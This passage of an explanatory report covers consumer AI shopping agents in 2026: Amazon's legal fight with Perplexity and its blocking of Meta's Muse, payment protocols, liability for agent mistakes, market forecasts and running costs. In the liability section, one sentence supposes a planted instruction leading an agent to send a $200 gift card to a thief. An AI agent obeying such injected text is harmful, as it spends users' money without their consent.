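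Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how data moves between the two companies, Amazon may be able to revive its hacking claim, because the ruling rests on that description. The amended complaint was the latest reported step as of early December 2026.

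### What the ruling leaves open

The judges ruled only on what counts as access under hacking law, on the facts then before them, and wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". In a footnote, they said Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

The reasoning may not cover agents that run in the cloud. Muse requests pages from Amazon using Meta's computers. A judge could still decide that the user is accessing the site, because the user gave the instruction, but Amazon would have a stronger argument than it had against Comet. If Google's agent moves to a cloud browser partway through a task because the user closes the laptop, the legal position might change too.

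Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, compares the case to two older ones. In one, a cable company's customers recorded programmes on its equipment, and the court treated the customers as the ones who made the copies. In the other, Ticketmaster won on several legal grounds against a company whose software helped brokers buy up tickets. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at how much an agent's maker does, though nobody yet knows how much involvement will make the maker liable.

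Customers may also be at legal risk if they are the ones accessing the site, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against them. Suing customers over small purchases would be expensive and unpopular, so closing their accounts seems a more practical threat. That might be enough to stop someone with years of orders, subscriptions and films in an Amazon account from using an agent there.

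Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent on 20 September, without waiting for a new ruling, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon from the agent. Shoppers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that the agent can't see passwords, but Meta still stores them, so this doesn't fully answer the complaint.

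Shops can block agents technically without a court order, so for now blocking is more effective than legal action. *FP-Agent* suggests that a determined shop can recognise most current agents, and an agent that runs in its maker's data centre should be easier to detect than one on a home computer. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports in its headline that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

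### Airlines, hotels and booking sites

The clearest example of a travel company that keeps agents out is United Airlines, whose website turned Muse away in the trial described earlier.

Airlines fought over automated access before AI agents existed. Ryanair sued Booking.com's parent company for selling Ryanair tickets without permission, and in 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had broken the same federal hacking law that Amazon later used. A judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair hadn't proved the required $5,000 loss. The case concerned a company that resold tickets, so it is only a partial guide to cases about agents that buy tickets for their users.

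Other travel companies are cooperating. When OpenAI launched Operator, it said it was working with companies including the travel site Priceline and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. In November 2025 Google announced partnerships with Booking.com, Expedia and several hotel groups, including Marriott, for bookings through its AI search.

Hotels have more to gain from such agreements than Amazon does. A hotel earns little from advertising on its own website, an empty room brings in nothing, and many hotels already pay booking sites to send them guests. Booking sites have more mixed incentives, because agents could bring them customers but could also find a hotel on Booking.com and then reserve the room directly with the hotel.

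### Agreed channels between shops and agents

A shopping protocol is a shared set of messages that lets an agent order from a shop without operating its web page, much as a connector lets an agent use email. OpenAI and Stripe published one, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with the shop-software company Shopify and several large retailers.

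With such a protocol, the agent sends the shop the user's choice of product and delivery address. The shop replies with the stock, tax, delivery charge and total. If the user agrees, the agent sends the payment details, and the shop accepts or refuses the order. The shop remains the seller, so it still handles returns and knows who its customer is.

This removes several causes of failure. The agent doesn't have to find a small button or read a calendar from a screenshot, and the shop knows that it is dealing with an agent. But only shops that join can use the channel. The agent may favour them over a cheaper shop that hasn't joined, particularly if the agent's maker earns a commission.

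To pay a shop, Tasks in Gemini can use tokens from Visa and Mastercard through another standard, the Agent Payments Protocol, as Rijo reported when Google made Tasks free. A token replaces the card number and works only under set conditions, such as with one shop or one app, so a thief can't use it freely elsewhere.

Suppose a user asks Gemini to buy a laptop charger for no more than $40. Based on the design Google published in September 2025 and the usual working of card tokens, the payment would go roughly like this:

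1. The user has already saved a card with Google. With the bank's agreement, Visa or Mastercard has issued a token for it.
2. Gemini finds a charger for $34, and the shop confirms the model, the total price and the delivery date.
3. Gemini shows this order to the user and asks for approval.
4. The user approves, and their device adds a digital signature. The signed record, called a mandate, shows exactly what the user agreed to.
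5. Gemini passes the token and the record of approval to the company that handles the shop's payments.
6. The card network matches the token to the real card and asks the user's bank for the money. The bank can see that an agent took part, and it approves or refuses the payment.
7. The shop sends the charger, and the receipt appears in Google Wallet.

The protocol also allows purchases when the user isn't there. The user signs limits in advance, such as "buy this charger if the price falls below $25", and the agent can act within them.

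The signed record should help in some disputes. If Muse's double hotel booking had gone through a system like this, the record could have shown one approval and two charges. But a signature only proves that the user approved the order, and the order may be wrong. If Gemini picks a charger with the wrong plug and the user approves it without noticing, the record supports the shop's claim to keep the money. It also makes a careless approval worse for the user than a careless click in a chat.

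### OpenAI's retreat from buying inside ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, an early attempt to let people shop through an AI assistant with the sellers' agreement. Americans could buy from sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy without leaving ChatGPT, and OpenAI planned to add Shopify's merchants.

OpenAI later scaled back Instant Checkout. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, written after the two companies formed a partnership, describes the feature as "going through a makeover". One possibility Forrester imagines is that it could become an Amazon buy button, with Amazon handling the checkout and OpenAI learning how people shop.

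The surveys and the Amazon dispute suggest that Instant Checkout faced two obstacles, however much weight OpenAI gave them. Many shoppers want to make the payment themselves, and for them a link to the shop is enough. Shops also have reasons to keep the checkout on their own pages, where they can offer other products and build a relationship with the customer.

A shopping assistant also needs a good range of products to sell. Amazon, the largest online shop in the United States, told OpenAI to keep its programs off the site, including the one that fetches live information for ChatGPT's answers, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*. Amazon did this in robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may read on a site. The file isn't legally binding, but a company that ignores it will find it harder to negotiate a partnership.

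Muse's early users bought more than expected, so Instant Checkout's difficulties don't show that people refuse to buy through agents in general. Muse can also buy from shops that have never signed an agreement with Meta, so it started with a wider choice, at least until Amazon blocked it.

### Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing

Google's terms make the user bear the loss from a mistaken purchase. The law gives users some protection, but lawmakers wrote most of it to deal with stolen cards and dishonest shops, not mistakes by an agent.

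In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if someone else uses the card without real or apparent permission and the cardholder gets no benefit. A user who connects a card to an agent and approves a hotel booking has given permission, even if the date is wrong, so the $50 limit probably doesn't help with the most common kind of mistake.

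Debit cards offer less protection. A customer who gives someone their card or login is generally liable for the payments that person makes until the customer tells the bank to stop them. A bank might argue that the same applies to an agent.

Card companies also let customers dispute a charge if the goods never arrive or don't match the description. But a shop that delivers exactly what the agent ordered has done nothing wrong. In nearly every American state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act says that automated programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a seller's automated system, but it is less clear whether that covers a mistake by the buyer's own agent.

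The right to change one's mind about a purchase is often more useful than the right to dispute the payment, but it depends on what the agent bought.

| What went wrong | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong charger | The shop's return policy applies | The buyer can withdraw within 14 days of delivery, but may have to pay for the return |
| Hotel on the wrong date | The hotel's cancellation terms apply | The hotel's terms apply, because the 14-day right excludes rooms booked for set dates |
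| Flight on the wrong date | The airline must offer free cancellation or a free hold for 24 hours, if the user books with it at least a week ahead | The terms of the ticket apply |
| Payment the user never authorised | The $50 limit applies to credit cards | The bank must normally refund the payment |

A European who asks an agent to buy a charger takes little risk, but one who asks it to book a nonrefundable hotel room may lose the full price. An American whose agent books the wrong flight may get a full refund, but only if they read the confirmation within a day. This is a strong reason to check the dates first.

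EU law also requires a shop to label its final order button so that the buyer knows that clicking it means agreeing to pay. If the shop doesn't, the contract doesn't bind the consumer. The rule was written for people who see the button themselves, so a court would have to decide whether it is enough for an agent to read the label or whether the agent must show it to the user.

The hardest cases are purchases that the user neither wanted nor approved. For example, a planted instruction could make an agent send a $200 gift card to a thief. The user would get no benefit, which would support a claim of unauthorised use. But the bank could reply that the user gave the agent access to the card, and so apparent permission to pay. It might also cite the Ninth Circuit's view that an agent is a tool, not a person, to argue that the user made the payment. The judges limited their ruling to access under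 hacking law, so it doesn't settle whether the user made the payment.

The view that an agent is only a tool helped Perplexity, but it could hurt the company's customers, because an agent's maker can then say that the user did the shopping. The user would need another ground for a claim against the company, such as that it sold a defective product. New EU rules extend product liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they cover only injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. They might apply if an agent destroys someone's family photos, but they wouldn't cover a booking at the wrong hotel.

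A European user could also argue that a term like Google's is unfair. EU law lets courts set aside standard terms that put consumers at too great a disadvantage. The company would probably point out that it warned about mistakes and asked for approval. The strength of that defence may depend on whether the approval request showed the date.

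## What forecasts claim about a next large market

Forecasters expect agents to become a major way to shop by 2030, although it is still unclear which sites an agent may use and who pays for its mistakes. Their estimates of purchases through agents in the United States that year range from $190 billion to $1 trillion, and the largest figure for agents in general is $17.5 trillion. Most of that money would go to sellers, so the market for agents themselves would be far smaller.

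### The argument for a next wave

More than a billion people already use chatbots, and they can get an agent in an app they already have, without buying a new device. Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026* compares generative AI with smartphones. Eight years after the first iPhone, 68% of American consumers used a smartphone as their main mobile phone. Three years after ChatGPT came out, 38% of American online adults had used generative AI. Forrester expects AI to spread much faster than smartphones did, because it is generally free and comes inside software people already use.

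Errands also take time that people would pay to save. Suppose an agent saves someone two hours a month, and they value their time at $15 an hour. The agent is then worth $30 a month to them, or $36 billion a year across 100 million such people. Companies could charge for part of that value even if nobody bought anything through an agent. But two hours is a lot to save. In the earlier example with a 10% error rate, a user who checked the result saved about six minutes per task, so they would have to delegate about 20 tasks a month.

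Better models would help, and scores on computer tasks have risen quickly. If the error rate in the example fell to 5%, 15 tasks a month would be enough.

A few companies can put an agent in front of almost everyone. Meta says it built Muse for billions of people, who can message it in WhatsApp as they would a friend. Muse's launch shows how much this reach can matter. *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026) cites data from the security company HUMAN in which Muse accounted for an average of 72% of daily requests from AI agents in October 2026, only a month after launch. Such a large share so soon also suggests that other agents were making few requests.

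Mark Zuckerberg made the most ambitious version of the argument in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. He wrote that everyone will have an agent working "24/7 on your behalf" on their health, finances, career and home. His own agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter at weekends and orders the ingredients. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra computing power to those who wanted it.

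Zuckerberg also argued that a person can ask only so many questions in a day, but that AI could invent an unlimited number of valuable things for them. If he is right, people could use agents far more than they use chatbots.

Zuckerberg's essay doesn't estimate how many people would pay, or for what. He accepted that people won't adopt agents they don't trust with sensitive details and tasks. Meta also had a product to sell, since it launched its agent, Muse, four weeks later. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes the future he envisions as "primarily good for Meta". On the day of the launch, Ortutay (2026) asked in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* whether people will use Muse.

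Companies can clearly reach many consumers, but demand for agents is much less certain. A billion chatbot users may want answers without wanting an agent to do tasks for them, and fewer than one in five Americans who have heard of agents use one.

### The main forecasts for 2030

Most forecasts concern shopping, because its value is easier to estimate than the value of a better-organized inbox. The best-known forecast is *The agentic commerce opportunity*, which the consulting firm McKinsey published in October 2025. Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel (2025) estimate that by 2030 agents could "orchestrate" $900 billion to $1 trillion of American retail revenue, and $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide. The figures cover consumer goods but exclude services such as travel.

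Schumacher and colleagues expect agents to spread faster than online shopping did because agents can use existing websites. About 100 million people were online in 1999, compared with nearly 5.6 billion in 2025. The team describes its estimate as early and its assumptions about shops' readiness as moderate. The estimate combines census data with forecast adoption rates, but those rates aren't given alongside it, so readers can't check the calculation.

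The investment bank Morgan Stanley is more cautious. Its *Here Come the Shopping Bots* (2025) forecasts that Americans will spend $190 billion to $385 billion online through agents in 2030. The lower figure is 10% of online retail, which the bank considers likely, and the higher is an optimistic 20%. The bank assumes that nearly half of online shoppers will use an agent by then, according to Briefly's *Morgan Stanley*, a digest of its research note. If those shoppers spend as much online as everyone else, about a fifth of their online spending would have to go through agents to reach the lower figure, and about two-fifths to reach the higher one.

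Morgan Stanley supports its forecast with a survey, from which it estimates that 23% of Americans had bought something via AI in the past month. A survey of more than 2,000 American consumers by the consulting firm Bain found that only 10% had ever completed a purchase using AI, according to The Paypers. The two figures can't both be right if they measure the same thing. Morgan Stanley's respondents may have counted purchases they made themselves after asking a chatbot for advice.

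Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) puts the American market at $300 billion to $500 billion, or 15% to 25% of online sales. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) projects nearly $300 billion of "AI-driven commerce", or about 15%.

Forecasts that cover more than the United States are larger. The research company Juniper first projected $1.5 trillion by 2030, according to TechNode Global, and later $3.5 trillion and 1.3 billion users by 2031, according to Hello Partner's *Agentic Commerce Users Could Reach 1.3 Billion Globally by 2031*. MediaPost's *PHD, WARC* (2026) reports that an advertising agency and a marketing research company forecast $3.35 trillion in ten countries. The consulting firm Deloitte gives the highest figure, writing in *Agentic AI is transforming commerce and payments* that agents "could drive up to $17.5 trillion in commerce" by 2030, three and a half times McKinsey's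 highest worldwide figure.

| Forecaster | What the total counts | Amount | Adoption or share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | American retail revenue that agents "orchestrate", goods only | $900 billion to $1 trillion in 2030 | Rates not given with the estimate |
| Morgan Stanley | American online spending through agents | $190 billion to $385 billion in 2030 | Nearly half of online shoppers |
| Bain | American purchases that agents start, influence or complete | $300 billion to $500 billion in 2030 | 15% to 25% of online sales |
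| EMARKETER | American "AI-driven commerce" | Nearly $300 billion in 2030 | About 15% of online sales |
| Juniper | Worldwide transactions through agents | $3.5 trillion in 2031 | 1.3 billion users |

All of these forecasters could benefit from interest in agents. McKinsey, Bain and Deloitte advise companies on preparing for them, Morgan Stanley serves investors in internet companies, and EMARKETER and Juniper sell market research. Their figures may still be right, but a high estimate attracts clients now, and nobody can check it until 2030.

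In a later report, McKinsey repeats the worldwide range but writes that agents could "mediate" the purchases. In 2026 ICSC, which represents shopping centres, published a report with McKinsey that repeats the figure of up to $1 trillion for the United States. Axios' *AI is changing shopping* (2026) covers that report and states that AI shopping "could drive" up to $1 trillion in spending. A reader could easily take that to mean $1 trillion of extra sales, which McKinsey never forecast.

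### Why the totals can't be compared

Bain counts purchases "initiated, influenced, or completed" by AI agents, including agents that belong to the shop, but excludes shopping in which AI helps only with search or discovery. If a shopper asks ChatGPT which laptop charger to buy and then pays a shop $34 for it, Bain leaves the purchase out. If the shop's own AI agent persuades her to choose a different $34 model, Bain counts the full amount, even though she makes the payment herself. Yet Bain concludes that AI will be "completing up to a quarter of transactions", a much stronger claim than its definition supports.

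Purchases through a shop's own agent may benefit the shop, but not Meta or OpenAI. If most of the $300 billion to $500 billion that Bain forecasts went through agents run by Amazon and Walmart, the forecast could come true while independent consumer agents stayed a niche product.

The forecasts disagree even about 2026. Morgan Stanley starts from $8 billion of American purchases this year, according to the brokerage Interactive Brokers, while EMARKETER starts from just under $50 billion. The most likely reason for this sixfold difference is that "AI-driven commerce" includes many purchases that an agent didn't make. Uncertainty about the future can't explain it, because the year is almost over.

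Muse's early results allow a rough check of the lower figure, $8 billion for the whole year. If a quarter of its 10 million accounts had each made one $200 purchase in the first six weeks, the total would be $500 million. Some of those accounts belong to people who never came back, but some buyers probably bought more than once. Muse launched only in September, so $8 billion looks more like an upper limit than a cautious estimate.

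McKinsey's total is also much larger relative to online shopping. Morgan Stanley's and Bain's percentages both imply that Americans will spend $1.9 trillion to $2 trillion online in 2030, and McKinsey's $1 trillion would be about half of that. Its estimate covers all retail, so it may include purchases in physical shops that an agent helped to plan.

Juniper's forecast requires the biggest change in behaviour. Juniper forecasts $8 billion of worldwide purchases in 2026, or about $27 for each of just under 300 million users. Its figures for 2031 imply more than four times as many users, spending an average of about $2,700 each, 100 times as much as in 2026.

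### From purchases to revenue

Forecasts of purchases measure gross transaction value, the total price of everything people buy through a channel. The take rate is the share of this that the intermediary keeps as revenue. If people bought $1 trillion of goods through agents and the agents' makers kept 2%, their revenue would be:

$1 trillion × 0.02 = $20 billion

OpenAI had planned to earn money this way, by taking a cut of purchases in ChatGPT, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* (2026). The 2% is only an example, and the result depends heavily on it.

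| Purchases in 2030 | Revenue at 1% | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $190 billion (Morgan Stanley, likely) | $1.9 billion | $3.8 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $385 billion (Morgan Stanley, optimistic) | $3.9 billion | $7.7 billion | $19.3 billion |
| $1 trillion (McKinsey, United States) | $10 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| $5 trillion (McKinsey, worldwide, upper end) | $50 billion | $100 billion | $250 billion |

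Even these amounts assume that every purchase earns a commission. If an agent only recommends a product and the shop pays nothing for the referral, the agent's maker earns nothing from the sale. If shops paid commission on only a quarter of the $1 trillion, revenue at 2% would be $5 billion.

Part of the revenue would also come from existing intermediaries. Suppose a booking site earns $30 when it sells a $200 hotel room. If an agent finds the room through that site and the AI company gets $4 of the $30, the site earns $4 less. If the agent books directly with the hotel for a $4 commission, the site loses all $30 and the hotel keeps the other $26. The AI company gains $4 in both cases, but intermediaries as a group, including the AI company, earn no more than before.

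Advertising could move in the same way. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that companies could charge for prominent placement in agents' recommendations. A charger company might then pay an agent's maker for the position it now buys on Amazon. Muse carries no advertising, but Meta is exploring other ways to earn money from commerce, according to Axios.

Morgan Stanley's figures suggest that about 70% of spending through agents in 2030 would have happened online anyway. The bank's optimistic forecast for that spending is $385 billion, but it expects agents to add at most $115 billion to American online sales. Some of that $115 billion would presumably come from physical shops.

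Revenue taken from existing intermediaries is worth as much to Meta or OpenAI as new revenue, and $20 billion a year would be a large business. But those intermediaries will fight to keep it, as Amazon already is. These sums also exclude subscriptions, which could bring in money from people who never shop through an agent.

### The year of agents

In early 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that he expected the first AI agents to join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". A year later, The Information judged that he had been too optimistic. ChatGPT agent missed its target for weekly users, and OpenAI cut its forecast for 2025 agent revenue in half, to $1.4 billion.

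OpenAI had better data on its users than any outside forecaster, and it was forecasting less than a year ahead. McKinsey and Morgan Stanley were forecasting about five years ahead, for products that mostly didn't exist yet.

The evidence behind a forecast can change quickly. McKinsey's October 2025 report cites OpenAI's new Instant Checkout, Operator and a shopping tool from Perplexity as signs that shopping through agents was becoming "an imminent reality". OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester, about five months after its launch.

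Altman's prediction was about work, though, and it looks more accurate there, since coding agents spread quickly in the following year and a half. For consumers, 2026 is a better candidate for the year of agents, because Muse, Dots and the free version of Tasks in Gemini all arrived between September and November. The forecast of useful products was about a year early, which matters little over a decade but is a serious error for a company that had planned its income around that forecast.

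### What happened to voice shopping

Forecasters made similar claims about voice shopping in 2018, when millions of people were buying smart speakers such as Amazon's Echo. The consulting firm OC&C estimated that Americans had spent $1.8 billion through voice assistants in 2017 and projected that they would spend $40 billion in 2022, according to *Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S.* (2018). An OC&C partner called voice shopping "the next major disruption in the retail industry". Capgemini, another consulting firm, expected about 40% of consumers to use a voice assistant instead of an app or website within three years, according to Retail Dive.

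OC&C forecast that the share of American homes with a smart speaker would rise from 13% to 55%, a little over fourfold, and that total spending by voice would rise 22-fold. Each home with a speaker would therefore have to spend about five times as much by voice. Juniper's forecast for agents also has the number of users growing about fourfold, but it has spending per user growing 100-fold.

The starting figure was already doubtful. OC&C found that 36% of smart speaker owners used them for shopping, while other surveys found 22% or 23%. In August 2018, The Information reported that only 2% of Alexa owners had used their speakers to buy something from Amazon that year, and that about 90% of those who tried it didn't try again (Quartz, *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice*, 2018). Amazon disputed the figures but gave no others.

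Amazon had sold about 50 million of the speakers, so 2% is about a million buyers. If each spent $300 a year, OC&C's estimate for a voice shopper, they would spend $300 million in total, a sixth of the $1.8 billion OC&C had assumed for the year before. The comparison is rough because it covers only purchases from Amazon and only part of 2018. But it suggests that much of the forecast was based on people's answers in surveys, as Morgan Stanley's 23% is now.

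Amazon said that voice shopping orders through Alexa tripled in the 2018 holiday season compared with the year before (Reisinger, 2018, *Amazon Says Alexa Voice Shopping Tripled During 2018 Holiday Season*). That is faster than the growth of about 86% a year that OC&C's forecast required. But Amazon didn't publish the number of orders, so the total may still have been small.

Voice shopping never became a major way to buy things. Reliable totals for 2022 are hard to find, so it isn't clear how far short of $40 billion it fell. People kept using their speakers for other things. In a survey Quartz cites, 38% of owners checked the weather, and shopping wasn't among the common uses listed.

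Agents should have some advantages over smart speakers. An agent can show pictures, prices and the final order on a phone, whereas a speaker can't easily show three chargers side by side, so a shopper has to accept a suggestion or listen to a long list. An agent can also compare many shops, while Alexa mostly sold things from Amazon. Groceries were the most common voice purchase, but the average purchase through Muse is over $200, so a buyer has more to gain from a careful comparison.

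Agents face other obstacles much like those voice shopping faced. In a 2018 survey cited in strategy+business's *Shopping by Voice a Hard Sell for Consumers*, 13% of consumers said security concerns kept them from using AI devices. Agents request far more access than smart speakers did, including access to the user's mailbox. ChatGPT agent lost most of its users within months, as voice shopping apparently did.

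The closest parallel is Alexa, which millions of people used every day for the weather without ever ordering anything. People could likewise come to rely on an agent for their email and calendar but not shop through it. Agents would then be popular without creating the shopping market that most forecasts describe.

### Early sales and the sceptics' case

Forrester wrote in mid-2026 that "true autonomy is rare" and that the hype was ahead of people's behaviour. Most products that companies called agents still only talked about shopping, while people made the decisions and paid.

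The results of Instant Checkout support this. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) reports that Etsy had millions of items available through the feature but didn't see a large volume of sales. OpenAI's staff realised that people were researching products in ChatGPT but not using it to buy them. Shopify's president said in March 2026 that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. With so few shops taking part, low sales are weak evidence of what customers wanted.

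Walmart's figures are more informative because they compare two ways of buying from the same shop. Its conversion rate, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was a third as high inside ChatGPT as when people clicked through to its website. The checkout may not account for the whole difference, because the chat offered only some of Walmart's products and the people who clicked through may already have been keener to buy.

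Supporters of agents can argue that Instant Checkout was too poor a checkout to be a fair test of agents. It handled one item at a time, and Walmart's Daniel Danker said customers feared they would receive five boxes instead of one. It also lacked coupons, loyalty points and live stock figures. An agent that operates a shop's ordinary website can use the normal basket and avoid most of these problems, if the shop allows it. Walmart does, but Muse's users have had trouble at Delta, Yelp, eBay and Pizza Hut, as well as Amazon, according to Mousicos.

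Sceptics accept that AI already influences what people buy. Forrester notes that people who arrive at a shop's website from a chatbot tend to buy, and Expedia told Modern Retail the same about its own visitors from chatbots. But a chatbot can send customers to a shop without being an agent. If people are content to place the order themselves, Bain's "influenced" purchases could grow quickly while purchases that agents complete stay rare.

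HUMAN's data fits either view. Of the requests it recorded from Muse, 84% were for product and search pages. People may mostly use Muse for research, or the agent may look at twenty products before each purchase, in which case most of its requests would be for these pages even if it bought something every time.

The investment firm Activant Capital says the forecasts may be right about the direction, but that they don't explain where an agent would be useful enough to change how people buy. It suggests that people would welcome an agent that ordered batteries, but not one that ordered a car. At a 2% take rate, though, a $10 pack of batteries earns the agent's maker 20 cents.

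Activant considers online shopping the best historical comparison, since it grew large without replacing physical shops. Online sales took nearly two decades to rise from about 1% to 10% of American retail sales. Morgan Stanley expects agents to go from 1% to 10% of online sales in four years. McKinsey would reply that shoppers in 2000 first had to get an internet connection and trust a website with their card, which today's shoppers have already done. But they still have to trust an agent with the card, and in Bain's survey only 24% said they were comfortable buying through AI.

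## What company finances show about prices, revenue and running costs

Companies already have to pay for the computers that run agents, regardless of how much people spend through those agents in 2030. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2026 that Muse needs a lot of computing power, and that it will need both lower costs and more income to become profitable. Most people use Muse without paying, and in November Google made its own agent free in six countries.

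### How an agent can earn money

A subscription brings in the same amount however much the user delegates, so heavy users can cost a company more than they pay. With a commission, the seller pays the company a share of each purchase, so revenue grows as users buy more through the agent, but tasks such as sorting a mailbox bring in nothing. A company can also sell advertising in the agent, or use what the agent learns to sell advertising elsewhere.

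A company can also benefit from an agent that earns no revenue itself if the agent keeps people using the company's other products. For example, someone whose agent works best with Gmail and Google Calendar has a reason to stay with both, and with the browser and search engine through which Google sells ads.

OpenAI relies mainly on subscriptions. It tried earning commissions through Instant Checkout, which it withdrew after about five months. In early 2026 it began testing ads for people on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. Perplexity gives away its browser, Comet, and sells subscriptions to its wider AI service.

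Meta wants several kinds of income from Muse. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said the agent should be free for most people, and that businesses would probably pay a fee on purchases it helps to arrange. People who want the most advanced models or want to use Muse more would subscribe, and so would companies that use it for work. Users could also choose to let Muse improve the ads and posts they see in Meta's other apps.

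Meta usually builds a large audience before it tries to make money from a product. Zuckerberg told an analyst that Meta will start doing so "somewhat sooner" with Muse because of the computing costs and the amount of shopping people already do through it, according to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*.

### What users pay

| Product | Price | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Free for most uses, or $20 or $100 a month | Subscriptions, with seller fees planned |
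| Tasks in Gemini | Free in six countries since 17 November 2026 | Google's paid plans and its wider platform |
| Dots | Part of paid ChatGPT plans | Subscriptions |
| Comet | Free since October 2025 | Perplexity's paid plans |

Prices have fallen quickly. In January 2025, people needed a $200-a-month ChatGPT plan to use Operator. Six months later, its successor, ChatGPT agent, came with the $20 plan. Perplexity also limited Comet at first to people who paid $200 a month.

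Muse's paid plans mainly give subscribers more use, which Meta measures in tokens of text. The $20 plan includes 500 million "Muse tokens" a week and the $100 plan includes 3 billion, according to *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026). Subscribers can also have Muse phone businesses in the United States, though many businesses hang up on AI callers.

*Google just made its best Gemini agent free* (Bonggolto, 2026) lists calls to businesses, shopping and help with managing the day among the free functions of Google's Gemini agent. The agent previously cost $19.99 a month.

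Google may have dropped the charge because too few people would pay it, but competition is at least as likely a reason. Muse had been free for ten weeks, and people who got used to it might have turned to Google for fewer searches. Cheaper models may also have made a free version affordable. The change suggests that Google values a large number of users more than subscription revenue, and makes it harder for anyone else to charge $20 a month for basic errands. OpenAI still seems to think some people will pay, since it brought Dots to paying subscribers in Europe two weeks later.

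Meta may charge about as much in India as in the United States. Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* reports unconfirmed prices of ₹1,799 and ₹8,999 a month for the two plans (about $20 and $100). Incomes and advertising prices are much lower in India, but a task takes as much computing power there as anywhere else.

### Why an errand costs more than an answer

A chatbot can often answer a question after reading it once. An agent has to read the situation again at every step, usually together with a record of what it has already done. If it starts with *S* tokens of instructions and adds *P* tokens at each of *n* steps, the total it reads is:

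*nS* + *P* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

Suppose the instructions take up 5,000 tokens, each new page with the agent's notes on it takes up 2,000, and the agent rereads everything so far at each step. Over 30 steps, it reads 150,000 tokens of instructions and 930,000 tokens of pages and notes, or 1,080,000 in total. If it writes 200 tokens per step, it writes only 6,000 in total, so almost all of the cost comes from reading.

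The prices Meta charges developers for its models give a rough idea of running costs. Muse Spark 1.3, the version Meta linked to when it launched Muse, costs $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written. Muse Ember, a smaller model that Meta released on 9 November, costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026).

| Work | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost with Spark 1.3 | Cost with Ember |
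|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answer | 1,000 | 500 | 0.3 cents | 0.04 cents |
| Errand of 30 steps | 1,080,000 | 6,000 | $1.38 | 11 cents |
| Errand of 60 steps | 3,960,000 | 12,000 | $5.00 | 40 cents |

With Spark, the 30-step errand costs about 400 times as much as the answer. Doubling the number of steps more than triples the cost because the record gets longer as the agent works. Ember's prices also triple once the model reads more than 200,000 tokens at a time, which would happen at step 98 in this example.

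The token counts are invented, and real products can lower the cost. An agent can delete old screenshots from its record, and the company can store the part of that record the model has already processed, which is called caching. Ember charges $0.004 per million cached tokens, a twenty-fifth of its normal price. If the agent could reuse everything it had read before, the 30-step errand would cost about 1.4 cents with Ember.

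The table excludes other costs, such as each user's virtual machine and Sentinel's checks on what Muse does. Muse also keeps working after the user closes the app and makes unprompted suggestions, so it can use computing power on days when the user doesn't give it a task. Failed attempts also cost money, so if only 55% of errands succeed, as in the best result on EverydayBench, a cost of $1.38 per attempt becomes $2.50 per success.

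### The promised tenfold improvement

Zuckerberg said that Meta expects to improve Muse's "cost efficiency by more than 10x in the next year", and that this would make the agent profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale". Profitability therefore depends on higher revenue as well as lower running costs.

Ember makes the target look realistic. It cuts the list price of the example errand by a factor of about 12, and it appeared less than three weeks after Zuckerberg spoke. It also scores 36 points on a general intelligence index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 37 for Spark 1.3.

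But an index score doesn't measure whether Ember can book a hotel as reliably as Spark. Ember scored 36 points at its "Max" setting, which probably makes it generate more text than usual, and it would lose some of its price advantage if it needed more attempts. Meta's prices for developers may also be higher than its own costs, to make a profit, or lower, to attract customers. A cheaper model doesn't reduce the cost of the virtual machines either.

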